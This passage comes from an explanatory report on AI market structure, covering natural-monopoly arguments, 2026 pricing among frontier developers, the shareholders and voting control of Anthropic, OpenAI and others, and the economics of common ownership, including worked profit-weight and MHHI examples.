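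### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Even a close race could end with a single developer if AI is a natural monopoly. The technical condition is that costs are subadditive, meaning that one firm can supply any given quantity more cheaply than two firms could by dividing it between them. If *C* is the cost and the quantity *Q* is the sum of *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, then:

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, answering a question costs one cent, and customers want 100 billion answers. A single developer spends $1 billion on training and $1 billion on answers, or $2 billion. If two developers each train a model and supply half the answers, the total is $3 billion. The second training run adds 50 percent to the industry's costs and produces no extra answers. If the two models are identical, competition will also push the price down towards one cent, so neither developer will recover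 the cost of training. One will eventually leave, and the survivor can then raise its price.

Training a model is expensive and answering questions is cheap, so a developer's average cost per answer falls as it gains customers. Tejas Narechania made this argument about machine learning in 2022, and it underlies the case for regulation that Narechania later made with Sitaraman. According to Akimitsu's summary, Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra similarly argued in 2025 that large developers' advantages in computing power, data and talent push the market towards concentration.

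Narechania adds a feedback effect from data. A popular product collects more information from its users, which the developer uses to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. The first product in a market starts collecting this data before its competitors.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). They accept that training is expensive but argue that its cost should be judged relative to the size of the market. In the example above, if demand grew to a trillion answers, one developer would spend $11 billion and two would spend $12 billion between them, only 9 percent more. They suggest that GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train, while serving ChatGPT's users costs perhaps $5 billion and OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 was more than $13 billion.

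This calculation leaves out what a frontier developer spends on researchers, experiments and failed training runs. A second developer has to pay for most of these again. Goldstein and Salib attribute the frontier companies' losses mainly to investment in research and growth, but research is a fixed cost. If each generation of models costs much more to develop than the last, fixed costs could grow as fast as the market.

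Goldstein and Salib's argument about fast followers is better. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. A model that costs $1 billion today would therefore cost $125 million to match in two years. Ability also rises slowly with computing power, so a developer can save a lot of money by accepting a slightly weaker model. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure excludes DeepSeek's research, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excludes research too.

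Following the leading developers may be cheap partly because they sell access to their models. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) mentions distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model, as one way a leader's advantage spreads to competitors. A leader that kept its best model for internal use would prevent competitors from distilling it.

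Goldstein and Salib argue that developers no longer improve their models mainly with text from users. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many difficult problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Developers therefore compete to build good practice problems and virtual environments, and having more users doesn't help much with that. Goldstein and Salib admit that user data could become important again for work that is hard to simulate, such as an electrician's.

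Zhang and Zhang's mathematical model includes both feedback from users and pressure from rivals. When one developer improves, the others' existing models lose value, so even a leader has to keep investing to maintain its position. But if developers learn from user data quickly enough relative to how fast the data goes out of date, a balanced market becomes unstable and one firm wins. The model shows how both outcomes are possible, but it can't show which side of the threshold the real industry is on.

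Goldstein and Salib defend a modest amount of market power. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won a Nobel Prize in 2025 for work on innovation. Companies innovate most when they face enough competition to need new products but not so much that they can't profit from them. Goldstein and Salib think that about four frontier developers, with cheaper followers a few months behind, may be close to the ideal. Even if AI proved to be a natural monopoly, they wouldn't intervene for now. Nobody can predict which research will succeed, they argue, so it's better for many companies to try different approaches than for a regulator to set standards for a single company.

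### What 2026 supports

Events in 2026 mostly support Goldstein and Salib's view of the current market. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released models at or near the top of the rankings within about two months. Prices also fell. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* found that in September OpenAI and Anthropic both charged $10 per million input tokens (small units of text) and $50 per million output tokens. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40 in November. OpenAI set the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later.

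The price cuts are better evidence of direct competition than the identical prices that Journal du Net took as proof, because two companies that had quietly stopped competing on price might also charge the same. Mozilla found a longer trend that is also better evidence, with the price of GPT-4's level of performance falling from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in three years.

A natural monopoly could still emerge later. Investors are still paying for several developers to duplicate each other's research, and some of those developers might not survive if the money ran out. Goldstein and Salib's argument also covers only models, not chips and cloud computing, where Narechania and Sitaraman see much of the problem.

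### Price and power

Low prices wouldn't prove that AI companies are under control. Goldstein and Salib themselves imagine a 2045 in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue but profit margins of about 1 percent. Competition keeps the companies from overcharging, but Goldstein and Salib still call them "immensely powerful" because they have automated about 6 percent of the world economy.

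If competitors are six months behind, the leader can't charge much for work such as summarising documents, because the weaker models do it well enough. In a conflict, though, the side with the weaker system may lose. The AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed it, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 did only about as well as a closed model from seven months earlier. The test shows that a gap of months can make a large practical difference, although it had no active defenders and so doesn't show who would win a real contest.

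Two results with the Firefox browser suggest the same. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, broke into six recent versions for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that programmers had written but users had not yet received. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Cyber, by contrast, found 81 serious flaws that nobody had known about. An organisation with only the open-weight model could do real damage, or test its own defences, but it might have no warning of an attack through flaws that only the stronger model could find.

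Open-weight models still limit some kinds of power. A developer that threatens to cut off a customer, or demands political favours in return for access, has less leverage if the customer can switch to a model three months older. Journalists and public agencies can also use these models without the leading developer's permission. This protection would weaken if AI research sped up, because the same lag in months would mean a larger gap in ability.

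## Who owns the competing AI companies?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division compete with each other, but their ownership differs. Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind. SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in 2026 and runs it as a division. Anthropic and OpenAI have each raised more than $100 billion from outside investors, and several of those investors also compete with the two companies, supply them or own part of both.

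These were the main holdings in early December 2026. The Anthropic percentages date from its listing on 19 November.

| Developer | Owner | Stake | Votes | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6% | None | Rival and supplier |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4% | None | Rival and supplier |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | About one-eighth | 50.1% on general matters | Neither |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of seven directors | Neither |
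| Anthropic | Nvidia | Under 5% | None on the shares it bought at the listing | Supplier |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Under 5% | None on the shares it bought at the listing | Rival and supplier |
| OpenAI | OpenAI's nonprofit | 26% in October 2025 | Appoints the board | Neither |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | 24% in September 2026 | No control | Rival and supplier |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | About 13% | No control | Supplier |
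| OpenAI | Amazon | Minority stake | No control | Rival and supplier |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | Minority stake | No control | Supplier |
| SpaceX's AI division | SpaceX | 100% | Musk controls SpaceX | Parent company |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | 100% | Alphabet's founders have long held most of its votes | Parent company |

### Anthropic

Before Anthropic's listing, news reports gave Amazon 14.7 percent of the company and Google 13.7 percent. These figures were projections from an amended filing and assumed a share price of $74, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The shares sold for $83, and Anthropic sold about 155 million more than it had planned. Google had agreed to spend about $10 billion, which would have bought 135 million shares at $74 but bought only about 120 million at $83. The final prospectus listed Amazon's stake as 14.6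 percent and Google's as 13.4 percent, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026).

The banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares. Prospectus percentages normally exclude such shares, and if these did, the actual stakes are about 0.15 percentage points lower.

At the offer price, Amazon's stake was worth $161 billion, nearly 6 percent of Amazon's own market value in mid-November. Google's stake was worth $147 billion, about 4 percent of Alphabet's market value at the time.

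Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic is larger than its 14.6 percent stake. Amazon invested largely through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives the conversion prices as about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan. If Amazon converted everything, it would own about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6 percent of the enlarged total. But it can convert notes only while its stake is at or below 12 percent, a limit it chose not to waive for the listing. The limit applies only to conversion, and Amazon already owns more than 12 percent, so NDTV Profit's report that Amazon can hold at most 12 percent of Anthropic was too simple. The unconverted notes still become more valuable when Anthropic's share price rises.

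Google's stake is capped at 14.99 percent. Under its purchase agreement, if $10 billion of shares had taken it over that limit, Google would have received fewer shares and put the rest of the money into a note.

Amazon and Google both hold Anthropic's Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as the Class A shares that the public can buy but no votes except where the law requires them. Asianet Newsable reported that the two companies would own 33.9 and 31.6 percent of the class, and together 28.4 percent of Anthropic. If so, Class N makes up about 43 percent of Anthropic, and its other holders own about 15 percent of the company. Anthropic doesn't have to name ordinary investors with less than 5 percent, so most of those other holders are not publicly known.

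A few of Anthropic's shareholders are known from the $26 billion private sale that accompanied its listing. Anthropic (2026) named seven buyers, including the memory maker Micron, which some press lists omitted. Google and Nvidia paid about $10 billion each, according to Lichtenberg and to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Nvidia's purchase came to about 0.9 percent of Anthropic, and the five smaller buyers together got roughly 0.5 percent. Microsoft had earlier committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion, both in late 2025, according to Nolan (2026) in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*.

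### Who controls Anthropic

Control of Anthropic is almost entirely separate from ownership of its shares. A single Class F share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the general vote but no claim on profits, under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The seven co-founders hold this share through a joint company, Founder LLC, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express. The founders also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, counting some options, but could sell many of them and keep their majority.

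The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a different special share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and know about fields such as AI safety and national security. The founders hold a majority of the votes for the other three directors. Class A shareholders, from pension funds to private individuals, split the other 49.9 percent of the general vote. A fund with 5 percent of the Class A stock would have about 2.5 percent of those votes.

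This arrangement keeps Amazon and Google from taking control, but it also prevents shareholders from joining together to vote out the board, as they can at most listed companies. That leaves the trust as the main internal check on Anthropic's founders.

The public sale brought in new owners for about 8 percent of the company but did not change the voting rules. The owners could change a good deal over the following year as restrictions on selling expire. Most existing investors agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and founders and holders of more than 0.5 percent agreed to wait up to 365 days, although The Tech Portal reports that about 3.6 billion shares are eligible for earlier sale. Class N stock generally becomes Class A stock when its owner sells to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake to pension funds, those funds would get votes that Amazon never had, but the founders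 would still have 50.1 percent of the votes.

### OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind

OpenAI doesn't plan to go public before 2027, so most information about its owners comes from their own financial accounts. Microsoft owned 24 percent of OpenAI in September 2026, down from 25 percent in June and about 27 percent in October 2025, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft didn't explain the decline, but it probably happened because OpenAI kept selling new shares to other investors, which reduces every existing owner's percentage.

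OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which received 26 percent of the commercial company in an October 2025 restructuring, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. New share sales have probably reduced that stake. The nonprofit has more influence than its percentage suggests, because it appoints the commercial company's directors under the 2025 terms. Microsoft gave up its control over OpenAI at the same time.

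The Japanese investment group SoftBank is the clearest case of a large investor choosing one side. It paid OpenAI $10 billion in each of April, July and October 2026, bringing its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13 percent. In November its chairman, Masayoshi Son, said in Tokyo that he had passed up a chance to invest in Anthropic because SoftBank had already invested in OpenAI, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). SoftBank also borrowed heavily. The terms of one $10 billion loan refer to the value of OpenAI's shares, and a large enough fall could force SoftBank to put up more collateral or repay early. SoftBank therefore has a strong financial reason to want OpenAI to win, and it is also OpenAI's partner in Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project.

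The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia took stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. There is good evidence that Microsoft has stakes in both, and Anthropic's own announcement confirms Nvidia's stake in Anthropic. The evidence that Google invested in OpenAI is weaker, because the Inquirer mentions it in a single sentence that covers four investors and two companies and gives no amounts. Shared owners can also hold very unequal stakes. Microsoft, for example, owns nearly a quarter of OpenAI but less than 5 percent of Anthropic.

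SpaceX's AI division and Google DeepMind have no outside shareholders, so investors have to buy shares in the parent companies. SpaceX went public in June 2026 at a value of about $1.77 trillion, most of which reflects businesses other than chatbots. In 2015, long before SpaceX owned an AI developer, Google and the fund manager Fidelity together bought just under 10 percent of the company. If Google has kept its stake, it has a financial interest in three of the four developers.

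### Venture firms that backed both sides

The Philadelphia Inquirer counted at least 95 investors that back both Anthropic and OpenAI, using September 2026 figures from the data company PitchBook. They make up about a third of Anthropic's roughly 300 backers and two-fifths of OpenAI's roughly 230. WIRED had found about 90 shared investors in June, also using PitchBook's data. According to NDTV's account of WIRED's analysis, almost 30 of the 90 were private equity firms, hedge funds or wealth managers, which often spread their investments. The rest were venture capital firms and individual early investors, and many of the 90 had also invested in xAI.

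The count shows how common the practice is but not how much money is involved. An investor who bought a few shares from a former employee counts the same as one who put in billions. The true number may also be higher, since private investments are hard to track.

Under the old rule against funding competitors, a venture capital firm typically bought a large stake in one company early, took a board seat and advised the founders. When Facebook went public in 2012, Accel owned 11.4 percent and one of its partners sat on the board. Benchmark had 11 percent of Uber and a board seat. A director learns a company's plans and weaknesses, so founders had good reason to object if their investor was also advising their main competitor.

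The change came partly because AI developers need so much money. Facebook raised $2.4 billion before it went public and Uber about $20 billion, while Anthropic raised more than $130 billion and OpenAI more than $180 billion. No ordinary venture firm could supply much of that, so the developers had to accept money from almost everyone. Venture funds had also grown larger and were backing more companies, which stayed private for longer. More than 20 firms had turned Anthropic down early on, when some regarded it as a science project. By the time it looked likely to succeed, a firm that already owned part of OpenAI could either break the old rule against backing competitors or pass up the investment.

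Sound Ventures, the firm of the talent manager Guy Oseary, was one of the first to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It already owned part of OpenAI when it met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, around 2023. It asked Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for permission, and both agreed. Sequoia also invested in both companies, on a larger scale. It first backed OpenAI in 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026), and invested in Anthropic in 2026.

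Some investors have backed only one of the competing companies. NDTV lists Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital as backing only OpenAI, and Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst as backing only Anthropic. Menlo set up a special fund in 2024 to collect $750 million from many smaller investors, which let it invest more in Anthropic than it could have afforded alone.

Most of the stakes are small by the standards of older venture deals. Asianet Newsable lists $3 billion from Sequoia, all invested in 2026. That sum would have bought about 0.8 percent of Anthropic at its February valuation of $380 billion, or 0.3 percent at its May valuation of $965 billion. Altimeter Capital, another investor in both companies, invested $2 billion in May for about 0.2 percent. ICONIQ Capital had one of the largest reported venture stakes, worth about $17 billion, or less than 2 percent of Anthropic at the May valuation.

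The small stakes help explain why Altman and Amodei tolerated the overlap. A firm with a 0.3 percent stake and no board seat has little power over either company and probably learns much less than Accel's partner did at Facebook. Ninety-five such investors might matter if they acted together, but their number alone isn't evidence that they do.

### Index funds

Index funds buy shares in every company on a published list, such as the Nasdaq-100, so they automatically own shares in competitors. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are already in that index. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic could become eligible after 15 trading days, which would be about 10 December 2026. If it joins, every fund that tracks the index will own shares in both Anthropic and Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind. The same could happen with OpenAI after it lists.

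Big fund managers already have indirect interests in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose one manager's funds own 7 percent each of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of Anthropic, so the funds indirectly own 7 percent of that stake, or about 2 percent of Anthropic. They also indirectly own about 1.7 percent of OpenAI through Microsoft's 24 percent stake. The indirect share of Anthropic is several times what Sequoia's $3 billion could have bought, yet a count of shared investors could leave the manager out.

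The manager can vote its shares in Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, but its indirect ownership of Anthropic and OpenAI gives it no votes at either company. After Anthropic joins the index, the manager will also have votes there, within the 49.9 percent that the founders left to others.

### Four kinds of owner

An owner's other activities can matter more than the size of its stake. The owners of the leading developers include diversified funds, competitors, suppliers and states, and a single company can belong to more than one of these groups.

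Diversified funds, such as index funds and venture firms that invested in competing AI developers, want their investments to do well as a group. They have no AI product to protect, though they may gain little from a price war between two developers in which they hold shares. But most of these funds hold small stakes with few votes, and those that also own shares in many other businesses may benefit when those businesses can buy cheap AI.

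Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic deserve more attention than the list of 95 shared investors because these two companies have a more direct conflict of interest. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models compete with Claude. Google's 13.4 percent stake is far larger than the typical venture stake, and Google also decides what Gemini costs and how quickly it improves. Anthropic's voting rules stop Google from running Anthropic, but they can't affect how hard Google competes with it.

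Chip suppliers such as Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC earn money whichever developer wins, as long as the winner keeps buying chips, so they have little reason to want less competition among their customers. They can still affect that competition because they decide which developers get scarce chips first. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are competitors as well as suppliers, so they could have more reasons than a company that sells only chips to favour one developer over another.

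States invest for profit too, but they can also want things a private fund does not need, such as data centres on their territory or early access to powerful models. Nolan lists state funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among Anthropic's backers. Singapore's GIC had put about $4.5 billion into Anthropic by 2026. Abu Dhabi has also invested in OpenAI through its state-backed investment company MGX, which joined a funding round in October 2024. These stakes are below the 5 percent at which Anthropic must name an investor. They give no government control of a developer, but they give several governments a financial interest in companies they may later have to regulate, buy from or restrain.

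## How can shared ownership weaken competition without any agreement?

Investors with equal stakes in two competitors lose money overall when one company wins a customer from the other by cutting its price. If managers act on their shareholders' interests, competition can therefore weaken without anyone making or even discussing an agreement.

Ariel Rubinstein and Menahem Yaari pointed out in 1983 that shared ownership can weaken competition without any agreement. A year later, *Financial transaction costs and industrial performance* (Rotemberg, 1984) modelled a manager who maximises a weighted average of the shareholders' interests, including their interests in other companies. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) distinguished a shareholder's claim on profits from any say in decisions. The distinction matters for AI because Amazon and Google have large claims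 on Anthropic's profits but almost no votes.

### Profit weights

A profit weight is the value that a firm's decision-makers put on one dollar of a rival's profit, relative to one dollar of their own firm's profit. At a weight of 0 they ignore the rival's profit. At a weight of 1 they care about it as much as their own, as they would after a merger. Vives (2020), in *Common ownership, market power, and innovation*, gives a formula that, for firm A's weight on the profit of firm B, comes to:

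w(A,B) = [Σ cᵢ(A) × fᵢ(B)] ÷ [Σ cᵢ(A) × fᵢ(A)]

*i* stands for each shareholder in turn, and Σ means adding up over all of them. Shareholder *i* has a portion cᵢ(A) of the control of A and receives portions fᵢ(A) and fᵢ(B) of the two firms' profits. The formula compares what the people who control A earn from B with what they earn from A.

Suppose a fund owns half of A and half of B, and each firm's founder owns the other half. If control is proportional to shares, which economists call proportional control, the fund adds 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, to the first bracket, and A's founder adds nothing. Each of them adds 0.25 to the second bracket. A's weight on B is therefore 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 0.5, so A's managers act as if every dollar B loses costs them 50 cents.

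Two firms can place different weights on each other's profits. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access*, a 2026 study of the lithium supply chain, gives an example in which two investors each own half of one firm, and one of them also owns all of a competitor. Under proportional control, the jointly owned firm places a weight of 1 on the competitor's profit, but the competitor places a weight of only 0.5 on the jointly owned firm's profit. A weight can exceed 1 if a firm's influential owners have more invested in the rival. The firm's managers would then give up a dollar of its profit to earn the rival less than a dollar.

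### An example with two firms

Two firms, A and B, sell the same product and choose how much to produce. The price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If A produces *a* units and B produces *b*, each earns a margin of 90 − *a* − *b* on every unit. With a weight of *w* on B's profit, A's managers choose *a* to maximise:

(90 − a − b)a + w(90 − a − b)b

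A's best choice of *a* satisfies 90 − 2a − b − wb = 0. The last term, *wb*, is the effect of shared ownership. An extra unit from A lowers the price of each of B's *b* units by 1, and A's managers care about a fraction *w* of that loss. If both firms have the same weight, each produces 90 ÷ (3 + w) units.

| Profit weight | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | HHI | MHHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
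| 0 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 25.7 | 48.6 | 992 | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| 1 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

A price of 55 is what a monopolist would charge. The firms could also reach it by forming a cartel and producing 22.5 units each, but *Mere Common Ownership and the Antitrust Laws* (Lambert, 2020) explains why cartels tend to break down. Each member can earn more by slightly undercutting the others. If A secretly increased its output to 33.75, the price would fall to 43.75. A would gain about 127 and B would lose about 253. Someone who owned only A would be better off, but someone with equal stakes in both would be worse off. Shared owners therefore have no reason to cheat, so they don't need to police a cartel.

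### The modified HHI

Each firm has half the market in every row of the table, so the HHI stays at 5,000 while the price rises by more than a third. The modified HHI, or MHHI, adds a term for profit weights:

MHHI = HHI + Σ w(j,k) × sⱼ × sₖ

Here *j* and *k* are two different firms, sⱼ and sₖ are their percentage market shares, and w(j,k) is the weight *j* gives to *k*'s profit. The sum counts each pair of firms twice, once in each direction. In the example, each direction adds *w* × 50 × 50, for a total of 5,000*w*. A weight of 0.5 adds 2,500, and a weight of 1 brings the MHHI to 10,000, the score of a monopoly.

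In this type of model, the industry's average margin, as a fraction of the price, equals the MHHI divided by 10,000 and then by the elasticity of demand. The elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. When the weight is 0.5, the MHHI divided by 10,000 is 0.75 and the elasticity is 0.944, which gives a margin of 79 percent.

The MHHI is less useful for testing whether shared ownership raises prices in real markets, because it depends on market shares as well as profit weights, and market shares change for many reasons besides ownership. Vives notes that later research has tried to relate prices directly to the profit weights.

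### A stake without votes

Cross-ownership affects the two firms differently. Suppose A buys a right to 13.7 percent of B's profits, without any votes, and B owns nothing in A. B's managers still maximise B's profit, but A's managers now have a weight of 0.137 on it. Their best choices satisfy:

90 − 2a − 1.137b = 0

90 − 2b − a = 0

A cuts its output from 30 to 27.1 because its silent stake in B means it bears part of the loss that its sales cause B. B makes up half of that cut by raising its own output from 30 to 31.4, so the price still rises from 40 to 41.4. A silent stake therefore makes only the firm that holds it compete less aggressively.

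B gains the most. Its profit rises from 900 to 988, while A's profit from its own sales falls to 853. A's share of B's profit adds 135, bringing A's total to 988, but A would have had 1,023 if both firms had kept producing 30. A's shareholders might therefore prefer managers who ignored the stake. This result depends on the firms choosing quantities. If they sold somewhat different products and chose prices, B would usually respond to a higher price from A by raising its own, and A would be more likely to benefit from taking its stake into account.

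The 13.7 percent is the stake Google was expected to hold in Anthropic after the listing, but the example is an illustration, not an estimate for AI. The demand and costs are invented, Gemini and Claude are not identical products, and more than two developers compete. Google also earns money by selling computing power to Anthropic. The direction of the effect should still be the same. The stake gives Google some reason to compete less hard against Anthropic, without giving Anthropic a similar reason to hold back against Google.

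The effect is stronger when shares carry votes. Suppose two founders each own 90 percent of their own firm and 10 percent of the other's. If each founder has sole control of their own firm, each firm gives the other's profit a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11, relative to its own. If control is proportional to shares, each founder also has some influence over the other firm, and the weight rises to 0.22. If the firms themselves held silent 10 percent stakes in each other, the weight would be 0.10. Vives shows that this order holds whenever there are as many investors as firms and the stakes are equal in size.

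### How owners could influence managers

Voting is the most formal way for shared owners to influence a company. *General Equilibrium Oligopoly and Ownership Structure* (Azar and Vives, 2021) describes earlier models in which two managers compete for shareholders' votes by building reputations for the strategies they would follow. In these models, the firm maximises a weighted average of its shareholders' interests, even though the shareholders never coordinate. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index-fund managers, together hold almost 20 percent of the average listed American company, so their votes often decide the result. One study found that a 10 percent increase in votes withheld from directors made turnover 24 percent more likely, which gives directors reason to care about those votes. At Anthropic, though, the founders have a majority of the general vote, and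 OpenAI's nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors.

Investors can also talk to managers. In Lambert's account of the theory, large institutions have more staff to monitor companies, more knowledge of business strategy and more money at stake than individual shareholders do. A fund could ask why margins had fallen, or whether a new data centre was really necessary, without asking anyone to raise prices. If it carried messages between competitors to help them fix prices, it would be organising a conspiracy, which antitrust law already covers.

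Executive pay may weaken competition without any conversation. A board can reward managers for beating their rivals, which gives them a reason to take business from those rivals even when it isn't very profitable. Shared owners have little reason to want this. Vives cites research by Miguel Antón and colleagues, who found that managers' wealth depended less on their own firm's performance in industries with more common ownership. Pay at the leading AI start-ups probably has the opposite effect. Anthropic's co-founders own a large block of its shares, so they gain a lot when it wins business from anyone else.

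Shared investors can also pass information between competitors. A company that knows when its competitor will release a model, or how much computing power it has ordered, can avoid an expensive race. *The effect of investor-driven information diffusion on excess comovement*, a 2026 study of share prices in China and the United States, describes institutions passing private information between companies they own to coordinate the timing of investments. However, it measures this flow from ownership records, not from records of what investors told companies. Shared information can also help customers if it stops a company from repeating a mistake or leads two companies to combine useful research.

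Investors' choice of whom to fund matters because a new developer needs a lot of money. In the two-firm example with profit weights of 0, a third firm with the same costs would lower the price from 40 to 32.5. It would earn about 506, and the two existing firms would together lose about 788. An investor with 10 percent of each existing firm would lose about 79 and would need almost 16 percent of the new firm to make up for it, before counting the cost of that stake. But refusing to invest protects the investor's existing holdings only if the new firm can't find the money elsewhere. One venture fund has little power to keep a developer out, but a large group of investors who all owned the same incumbents might have much more.

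*Free entry*, a 2024 paper on overlapping ownership, notes that the number of new American companies entering markets fell over almost 40 years while overlapping ownership rose. Some studies suggest the two trends are connected, but another prominent explanation is that starting a company became more expensive, for technological or regulatory reasons.

An owner can also weaken competition by doing nothing. Someone whose whole fortune is in one developer may keep pressing it to cut prices, hire a rival's best engineers or enter a new market. A diversified owner has less reason to press, which may leave managers free to avoid competing hard if they prefer. This channel is the hardest to detect because it leaves no vote, message or contract. It is also least likely to matter where managers want to win, as the founders of AI companies usually do.

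### Research

Shared ownership can increase research as well as reduce it. A company would normally reject a project that costs $100 million and earns it $80 million. But if competitors can use the results and gain $60 million from them, a company with a profit weight above one-third would go ahead. Shared ownership can also stop a project that an independent company would start. If a project costs $100 million and earns $140 million, but takes $60 million of profit from a competitor, a company with a profit weight above two-thirds would cancel it.

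López and Vives (2019), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, analysed this trade-off in a model where firms pay for research that lowers their costs. A spillover is the part of the benefit that reaches rivals without payment. More overlapping ownership increases both research and output when spillovers are high, and reduces both when they are low. At intermediate levels, firms do more research but produce less, so customers may pay more even though the technology improves faster.

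Vives cites an estimate that society would benefit from two to three times as much research as companies do, because companies ignore the gains to others. This makes the case for overlapping ownership worth taking seriously, but customers receive only part of those gains. In a working-paper version of their study, López and Vives (2017) found that even in markets with low concentration, the case is much weaker if the aim is to benefit only consumers rather than consumers and companies together.

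When the European Commission reviewed the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont in 2017, it said that large common shareholdings were a sign that makers of crop-protection products competed less on innovation than they would have with separate owners.

AI research has both kinds of effect. Knowledge spreads when researchers change jobs or publish, and when developers train their models on the outputs of competitors' models, though developers limit these spillovers by keeping their best methods secret. A new model can also take customers from an older one within days, and shared owners discount that kind of gain. The economic model therefore doesn't settle whether shared owners would want the leading AI companies to do more research or less.

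*Characteristics Design*, a 2026 paper, models firms that also choose their products' features. In this model, common ownership can have only a limited effect because each firm has some market power regardless of who owns it.

### Owners of the whole economy

The examples so far involve owners who invest in one industry, but an index fund may also own that industry's customers. In the two-firm example, a fall in price from 55 to 40 reduces the sellers' combined profit by 225 but is worth 787.5 to the buyers. If the buyers are companies that keep the savings as profit, a fund with equal stakes in the sellers and the buyers would want the lower price, while a venture fund that owned only the sellers would want the higher one.

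Azar and Vives built a model of a whole economy in which companies are large enough to affect wages as well as prices. When the model has only one industry, shared ownership reduces employment, real wages and workers' share of income, unless companies become more efficient as they grow. This happens because a company that hires more workers pushes up wages for every employer, so shared owners want each company to hire fewer.

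In an economy with several industries, a company that expands also increases demand for the other industries' products. Only an owner with shares in those industries benefits from that. In the model, more shared ownership within an industry always weakens competition, but more shared ownership across the whole economy can strengthen it. That happens when people are quite willing to work more for higher pay and customers don't easily substitute one industry's products for another's. A companion paper, *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2021), reports the same pattern in American airline prices.

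By this reasoning, an index fund with shares in AI developers and thousands of businesses that buy AI is less worrying than a fund that specialises in AI. Amazon and Google are harder to classify because they sell AI but also use a great deal of it in their other businesses.

In the same model, common ownership makes the market more concentrated when some companies are more efficient than others, because the efficient ones gain market share at the expense of the weak. Suppose that in the two-firm example B's unit cost is 30 while A's is still 10. If the firms ignore each other's profits, B has 31 percent of the market. With profit weights of 0.5, B's share falls to 6 percent and the price rises from 46.7 to 54.3. Shared owners see little point in B competing for customers that A can serve more cheaply. In AI, investors in both a leader and a struggling competitor might similarly want the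 competitor to stop paying for its own frontier models, even though the competitor would be the public's main check on the leader.

### Whose interests count?

The theory's weakest point is how it assigns control. Suppose four firms have market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, which gives an HHI of 3,000, and one fund owns 20 percent of each. If a separate founder owns the other 80 percent of each firm, proportional control gives profit weights of 0.06 and an MHHI of about 3,400. If each founder is replaced by 800 people who own 0.1 percent each, the weights rise to 0.98 and the MHHI to almost 9,900, close to the 10,000 of a monopoly, even though the fund's holdings are the same.

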